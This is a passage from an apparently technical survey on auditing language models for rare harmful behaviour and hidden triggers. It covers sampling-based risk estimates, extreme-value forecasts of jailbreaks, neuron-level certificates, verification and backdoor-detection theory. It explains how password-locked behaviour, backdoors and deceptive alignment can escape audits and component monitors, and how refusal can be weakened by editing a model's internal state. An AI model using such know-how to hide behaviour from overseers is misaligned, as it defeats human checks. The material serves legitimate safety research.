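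Parulekar and Liu also describe a 2026 method by Wilson Wu and colleagues that needs no samples. It approximates how a distribution of inputs changes as it passes through each layer. So far it applies to wide networks with random weights, not to trained transformers.

### Rare answers to one request

In the experiments above, the inputs were random and the model always output its top-scoring token. Chatbots usually choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a model can refuse the same request thousands of times and then comply.

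In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave language models 313 harmful requests without trying to trick them. When Llama-3.1-8B always took its most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

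To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, they apply importance sampling to the answers. They make an unsafe version of the model by partly removing the direction in its internal state that is associated with refusing. They then sample answers from this version and weight each one by

(probability under the original model) / (probability under the unsafe version).

If the unsafe, edited model gives a certain harmful answer 2% of the time and the original model gives it one time in a million, the answer has a weight of 0.00005. An answer that only the edited model would give counts for almost nothing, so the weights correct for the risk that an edit creates the behaviour it seems to reveal.

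If the unsafe version of the model differs too much from the original, a few answers with huge weights can dominate the estimate. To prevent this, the researchers mix the two versions, or switch back to the original after the first few tokens, and choose the combination that should give the most stable estimates. The results matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. Much smaller estimates are harder to trust, because 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to check them.

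The method needs access to the model's weights. It also relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful, so it misses any harmful answer that the second model labels harmless.

### Forecasting from a test to deployment

A model in use may receive millions of times as many requests as it did in testing, and most of the risk may come from a few of them. Angell and colleagues give a formula for the worst of n new requests. If F(τ) is the share of test requests whose risk is at most τ, the chance that at least one new request has a higher risk is

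1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

If 2 in 1,000 test requests have a risk above 10%, the chance that 1,000 new requests include at least one like that is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. The researchers plotted predictions against results for held-out requests and found a good match, though they give no figure for the error. Their data consisted of 25 rewrites of each of 309 requests, split at random, so rewrites of the same request could appear on both sides of the split. Predicting the risk of entirely new requests would probably be harder.

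If no test request has a risk above 10%, then F(τ) is 1 and the formula gives a chance of zero for any number of new requests. The auditor therefore has to extrapolate beyond the risks measured in the test.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For each test request, they measure the elicitation probability p, which is the chance that one answer shows the behaviour. They convert it to a score,

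ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p does. They then assume that, among the riskiest requests, the share S(ψ) with a score above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores. Since one request in n has a score above the 1/n level, setting S to 1/n gives the forecast

ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.

This means each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −ln p for the riskiest request by the same factor. Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 requests, the threshold for the riskiest 1% is p = 10⁻⁶ and the threshold for the riskiest 0.1% is p = 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, so each tenfold step multiplies it by two-thirds. Two more steps reduce it to 2.67 and then 1.78. The forecast for the riskiest request in 100,000 is therefore 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1.7%, although no request in the test had a probability close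 to that.

The forecast is sensitive to the highest values. If the threshold for the riskiest 0.1% were 10⁻³ instead, the factor would be one-half and the forecast would rise to about 18%. Fitting the line to ten requests reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it.

In the theory, the largest values from many distributions follow one of three patterns, and only one of these gives this straight line. Jones and colleagues chose that pattern partly by analogy with how language models improve as training increases, so whether it fits a given behaviour has to be checked against the data.

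One study tested forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. To save computation, it measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence for each substance. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

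Forecasts of how often a request would exceed a given risk had an average error of about 0.8 powers of ten, compared with 3.7 for the simpler method. The simpler method's error was larger because a small mistake about the riskiest requests leads to a large mistake about how common they are.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key piece of information. The average error in forecasting the worst request fell to 0.17 powers of ten, though the probabilities in this experiment were larger, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any request would succeed more than half of the time.

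Many requests can together carry a high risk even if each one is very unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If each of 100,000 requests has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%. Jones and colleagues can also forecast this combined risk, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when they start from 1,000 requests.

None of these tests covered more than about a thousandfold increase in the number of requests. Going from 1,000 test requests to a billion in use is a millionfold increase, and over that range a slight bend in the line could change the estimate substantially.

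### When the inputs change

All these estimates assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs. If the distribution changes but no input becomes more than K times as likely as it was in the test, the importance sampling formula shows that the behaviour becomes at most K times as likely. For the neuron that stayed silent on 20 million tokens, K = 1,000 would raise the upper limit from 1.5 in 10 million to 1.5 in 10,000.

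An attacker who knows the trigger can use it every time. If the trigger appears in one test input in a billion, K is a billion, and the limit no longer excludes anything. If the trigger cannot appear in the test distribution, no value of K is large enough.

Ordinary users can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer without trying, just by wording a request differently. Angell and colleagues asked Grok-3 to reword harmful requests without making them more persuasive. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was 5 × 10⁻¹². For the worst of 25 rewordings, it was 1.5 × 10⁻³, about 300 million times as high. Sampling confirmed that wording makes a difference. When each prompt was tried 100 times, Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer to 5% of 100 original requests and to 31% of their worst rewordings. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk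 of the underlying request.

Extrapolation can also fail when a trigger causes a sudden jump in a neuron's value. Suppose a neuron fires when its value exceeds 0, and on ordinary text that value is normally distributed with a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 1. The curve predicts that the neuron fires on about one token in a billion. If a rare word that appears once in 100 million tokens raises the value to 3, the neuron fires about ten times as often as predicted. A sample of 20 million tokens would probably not contain the word, so the auditor would have no evidence of the jump.

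The forecasts of Jones and colleagues have the same limitation. They can predict a jailbreak that works 2% of the time by extrapolating from weaker ones that work 0.01% of the time, but a model that responds only to an exact password may show no trend to extrapolate. The locks that Tan, Le and Williams-King studied would be easier to detect, since incorrect passwords of the right form also unlocked them. Jones and colleagues did not test changes in the distribution, and they acknowledge that real attackers may adapt to the model.

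Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution broad enough to give every possible input a nonzero probability. This makes the problem well defined but very hard. If the text consists of random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, a three-token password at a fixed position has a probability of 8 × 10⁻¹⁵, more than 100,000 times smaller than anything in their experiments. Importance sampling would have to find the password, and states recorded on inputs without it may contain no trace of the response.

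A very broad distribution of inputs also consists mostly of nonsense, on which a model might do almost anything by accident. Wu and Hilton therefore recommend defining the behaviour so strictly that the model could not produce it by chance. A working plan to disable the model's safeguards might meet that standard, but a neuron firing would not.

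## Proving that a component cannot respond

Every probability estimate depends on the inputs the auditor chose to sample, so a component might still respond to other inputs. For some components, the auditor can determine from the weights whether any possible input would produce a response.

### A certificate from the weights

To prove that a neuron can never fire, such as one of the dead neurons that Voita and colleagues found in OPT, an auditor needs a limit on the values it receives. In many transformers, a step called layer normalisation provides one. Before the neurons read a vector x of d numbers from the residual stream, the model subtracts the vector's average μ and divides by its standard deviation σ:

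zₖ = (xₖ − μ) / σ.

Layer normalization multiplies each normalized value zₖ by a learned scale γₖ and adds a learned shift βₖ. For any text, the entries of z add up to zero. Their squares add up to d, the number of entries, or slightly less because models include a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. The length of z is therefore at most √d.

A neuron with weights wₖ and bias b receives

b + Σₖ wₖ(γₖzₖ + βₖ) = c + Σₖ aₖzₖ,

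where c = b + Σₖ wₖβₖ is a constant offset and aₖ = wₖγₖ are the rescaled weights. Because the numbers in z add up to zero, subtracting the average of the aₖ from each of them does not change the sum. Let v be the resulting vector. The dot product of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths, so

neuron's input ≤ c + √d · ‖v‖.

If this maximum is zero or less, a ReLU neuron, which returns zero for any negative input, can never fire.

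Suppose d is 4,096 and v has length 0.05. The square root of 4,096 is 64, so z can raise the neuron's input by at most 3.2. If the offset is −4, the input never exceeds −0.8, so the neuron is provably dead.

If the offset is −2, the maximum is 1.2, so the neuron may still be able to fire. It would fire if the cosine similarity between z and v exceeded 2/3.2, or 0.625. For two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the similarity is typically about 0.016 in magnitude. Perhaps no real text produces a state so well aligned with v, but the auditor cannot assume that, because training can align states with a neuron's weights.

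Subtracting the average weight from each weight can be enough to prove that a neuron cannot fire. The example neuron from the introduction has weights 1, 2 and −1 and an offset of −4. If it read a layer-normalised vector of three numbers, its original weights, with a length of 2.45, would give an upper bound of √3 × 2.45 − 4 = 0.24. This is positive, so it does not rule out firing. Subtracting the average leaves (1/3, 4/3, −5/3), with a length of 2.16. The upper bound is then −0.26, so the neuron could never fire.

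*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves the special case of a neuron that takes only one number as input. No single zₖ can exceed √(d − 1), regardless of how deep the layer is or what the earlier layers computed.

The certificate therefore also covers residual streams that no text could produce, such as those an auditor creates by editing internal states or replacing tokens with freely adjustable vectors. It takes very little compute, so the auditor can apply it to every neuron on the survey's list before starting any search.

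Some models rescale the vector without subtracting its average, and for these the same argument works with the original aₖ in place of v. For smooth activation functions, the limit on the input still holds, but the maximum has to be further below zero before the neuron's output is practically zero. GELU returns about −0.17 for an input of −0.8, and almost exactly zero for an input of −4.

### Tightening the limit layer by layer

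The certificate covers every vector of the right length, including many that the earlier layers cannot produce. Bound propagation narrows this set by starting with the range of each input and calculating, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each later value.

Suppose this calculation shows that, for the neuron with an offset of −2, v · x never exceeds 0.5 and σ never falls below 0.4. Because the entries of v average zero, v · z equals v · x / σ, which is at most 1.25. The neuron's input then never exceeds −0.75, so the neuron is dead.

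The difficulty is keeping the ranges narrow. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and let a layer compute y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Both results lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, a method that stores only ranges gives the sum a range of −4 to 4. But the sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. The computed range is twice as wide as the true one because the method doesn't record that y₁ and y₂ depend on the same inputs.

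Linear bound propagation avoids this error by keeping an upper and a lower limit on each value as weighted sums of the original inputs. It still has to approximate any ReLU neuron that might be on or off. If the neuron's input x lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the method replaces the neuron's output with the upper limit

u(x − l) / (u − l).

For a range from −1 to 3, this limit is 0.75 at x = 0, where the neuron returns 0. Later layers multiply and combine such errors, so the limits loosen with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used simple ranges for some intermediate layers, the final limits moved by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and up to 792 in a six-layer one.

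Attention makes the problem harder because the weights a head gives to different tokens depend on one another. Suppose a head gives one token a weight between 0.5 and 0.7, another between 0.3 and 0.5, and a third between 0.2 and 0.4. The ranges alone would allow the first two weights to both be 0.5. But the weights must add up to one and the third is at least 0.2, so if the first is 0.5, the second must be 0.3. Zhang and colleagues build this constraint into their method.

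In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) find the exact worst case for a weighted average when the auditor knows only the range of each token's attention score. If the K tokens are sorted from lowest to highest contribution to the output, the lowest possible output always comes from giving the highest allowed scores to the tokens up to some point in the list and the lowest allowed scores to the rest. The auditor therefore needs to check only K + 1 combinations instead of 2ᴷ.

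Even so, the method certified 18% of cases in a synthetic test with four tokens, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32. It is still loose partly because it treats the scores as independent.

### Why exact answers are expensive

A ReLU neuron is either off or passes its input on unchanged. If the auditor fixes which neurons are off, the network becomes a linear function, and linear programming can quickly check whether any input in a given range produces the response. But 100 undecided neurons have 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of on and off. Exact verifiers therefore use branch and bound. They split the problem into two cases, one with a neuron on and one with it off, and calculate bounds on the output for each. They discard any case where the bounds rule out the response and split the others further.

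In the worst case, this can still take exponential time. Deciding whether a neuron can fire is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every network would also solve a huge family of puzzles for which nobody knows a fast method. One such puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, such as "A or B or not C". Anyone can turn this puzzle into a network. Each variable becomes an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, and the example clause becomes the ReLU neuron

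max(0, 1 − x_A − x_B − (1 − x_C)).

When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this neuron returns 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. To discourage values in between, the network adds a penalty of min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ) for each variable, which it can calculate as xᵢ − max(0, 2xᵢ − 1). Let P be the sum of the clause neurons' outputs and the penalties. A final neuron returns max(0, 1 − P).

If some choice of values satisfies every clause, P is 0 there and the final neuron fires. If no choice does, rounding the inputs to 0 or 1 always leaves at least one clause false. Moving the inputs away from those rounded values lowers the output of that clause's neuron by no more than it adds in penalties, so P stays at 1 or more and the final neuron never fires. An auditor who could always tell whether the final neuron is dead could therefore solve every such puzzle.

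Verification remains hard in the worst case even for smaller networks. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves this for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, and *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves it for networks only four neurons wide with one input between 0 and 1. Many particular networks are much easier to verify.

### What researchers had verified by 2026

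*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 verification programs. The winner proved the property or found a counterexample for 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The largest network, an image classifier with 138 million weights, was not a transformer. The two models in the vision-transformer benchmark had only 68,000 to 76,000 weights and two or three layers, and their designers had replaced layer normalisation with a simpler step. The task was to prove that changing each colour value in an image by at most 1/255 of its full range would not change the label.

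Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 programs, including the winner, gave answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, though the winner gave only one. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check. The layer-normalisation certificate is less exposed to such errors because an auditor can recalculate it in a few lines of code.

Zhang and colleagues worked with much larger language models but proved narrower properties. They tried to certify that a head would keep giving the most attention to the same token when every number in the embeddings of a short text changed by up to a small amount ε. For comparison, they searched for changes that would break the property.

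| Model and layer | ε | Certified | No counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (124 million weights), first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 medium (355 million weights), second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |

In GPT-2 small, the gap between the two percentages grew from 2.5 percentage points in the first layer to 30.2 in the second. Each certificate for GPT-2 medium took about 45 minutes. For layers after the first, the researchers estimated part of the error by sampling and added a safety factor, so those results are not strict proofs.

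They also certified that, for changes of up to 0.002, GPT-2 small's predicted next token stayed ahead of the other 19 leading candidates on 45 of 50 inputs, and ahead of the whole vocabulary on 20 of the 50.

According to the researchers' calibration, changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3% to 7% as large as the change from replacing a token with its nearest neighbour. The certificates therefore cover slight disturbances to one text, but not any other text. An auditor looking for an unknown trigger needs a proof that covers all texts. The layer-normalisation certificate provides one only because it addresses a much simpler question.

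In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) calculate limits on the probability that a language model's answer to a given prompt has some property. Their method, which they tested on five popular models, explores the tree of possible answers. If answers totalling 70% of the probability are safe, 5% are unsafe and 25% remain unexplored, the chance of an unsafe answer lies between 5% and 30%. Unlike a sampling estimate, these limits are certain, but they apply only to that prompt.

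### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

An auditor who understands how a model works can sometimes prove more with less calculation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests this idea on one-layer transformers that output the largest number in a list. Checking every list of four numbers between 0 and 63 would mean running the model on 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. Suppose an auditor believes that an attention head gives the most weight to the largest number and then copies it. The auditor can instead check how much more weight the head gives the larger number in each of the 4,096 ordered pairs and how well it copies each number, then combine the results into a minimum accuracy for the whole model.

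The researchers tried proofs based on different amounts of understanding. They found preliminary evidence that understanding shortens proofs and that more faithful explanations lead to tighter limits. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method partly because a vague or inaccurate explanation will not yield a useful limit. For an auditor, this makes the method a stricter test of an explanation than checking it on examples.

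The main obstacle is the small errors that the explanation does not describe. If 100 such errors could each change the output by 0.01, a proof has to allow for a total change of 1. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the total is typically about 0.1. The researchers suggest accepting arguments about the typical case instead, which would give estimates rather than proofs. Their models also lacked neuron layers and layer normalisation, so the method is far from ready for modern language models.

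### When hidden behaviour can be detected

Another line of theory asks when an auditor could detect hidden behaviour at all. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation. They define a game between an attacker and a defender, using functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from some class of functions.
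2. Chance selects a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function from the class that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The trigger must be random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take any two similar functions and call either one the original, so the defender could do no better than guess.

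The defender's task is also easier than auditing in advance, because the defender only has to recognise the trigger when it arrives. A monitor that checks each input to a deployed model has the same advantage.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the function class. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. It is 1 for functions that output yes above some threshold on a line, because no threshold gives yes for a smaller number and no for a larger one. For neural networks, it is roughly comparable to the number of weights.

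The defender wins by training several new models on the suspect function's outputs for random inputs, then comparing their majority vote on the given input with the suspect function's output. If the two differ, the defender flags the input as the trigger. If ε is one in a million and each new model trains on 200,000 examples, each training set has only about an 18% chance of including an altered output. Most of the new models therefore learn the original behaviour, provided that 200,000 examples are enough to learn it.

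When computing time is limited, this strategy works for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently. For decision trees, the defender does not need to learn anything. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf 15 tests deep applies to only one input in 32,768.

Suppose the attacker may change at most one answer in a billion. The original and altered decision trees must then make at least 30 checks in total on the trigger, or their outputs would differ on too many other inputs. At least one tree therefore makes 15 or more. If the trees have at most 100 leaves, the original makes that many checks on at most 0.3% of random inputs. The defender can flag any input on which the tree makes 15 or more checks.

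This suggests monitoring a neural network by flagging inputs that activate usually silent components, but Christiano and colleagues also give an example that would defeat such a monitor. One logical formula outputs 1 exactly when the last two of its n inputs are both 1. Another gives the same output except when the last input is 0 and all the others are 1. With 31 inputs, the two formulas disagree on one combination in about two billion. Yet at every step of the altered formula, each possible combination of that step's inputs occurs at least one time in eight, so no part looks inactive and a survey of individual components would miss the hidden behaviour. Rewriting the formula more simply exposes it, which suggests that an auditor may need to simplify a network before examining its parts.

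Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant behaviour that no efficient test can find. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who plants a trigger condition only through the labels of training examples lacks this protection, because a defender with as many labelled examples can reconstruct the condition by repeating the training. However, the defender must already have examples of the trigger, which an auditor usually lacks.

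A hidden capability that arises naturally does not fit the game exactly, because nobody chose its trigger at random. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* makes this point about models that behave well in training but not afterwards. In such a model, the trigger would depend on the model's own reasoning, and models retrained on its answers might acquire the same behaviour. ARC sees more promise in methods that examine how a network reaches its answer, as the decision-tree test does.

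### From one component to the whole model

Certificates for dead neurons combine easily because each certified neuron adds exactly zero on every input. The auditor can delete all of these neurons at once without changing any output. Any capabilities the model has must therefore be in the remaining components, which leaves the auditor fewer components to search.

A proof that one component lacks a capability does not rule out that capability in another. Zhang and colleagues trained a small transformer to detect repeated tokens and found that ablating either of two heads did not reduce its accuracy. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are a similar case.

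A capability can also be spread over components that could not produce it individually. Suppose the model outputs a dangerous instruction only if the score of some token rises by at least 2, and the auditor proves that none of ten neurons can raise it by more than 0.3. Together, they might still raise it by 3. To rule out the output, the auditor would need to limit the combined effect of all components that can influence the score.

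The certificate also applies only to the current weights. If a ReLU neuron never fires, its own weights receive no gradient, but fine-tuning can change the scales and shifts in the layer normalisation before it. For the neuron with an offset of −4, changes that raise its maximum pre-activation by more than 0.8 would invalidate the proof, so the auditor should recalculate the certificate after any fine-tuning.
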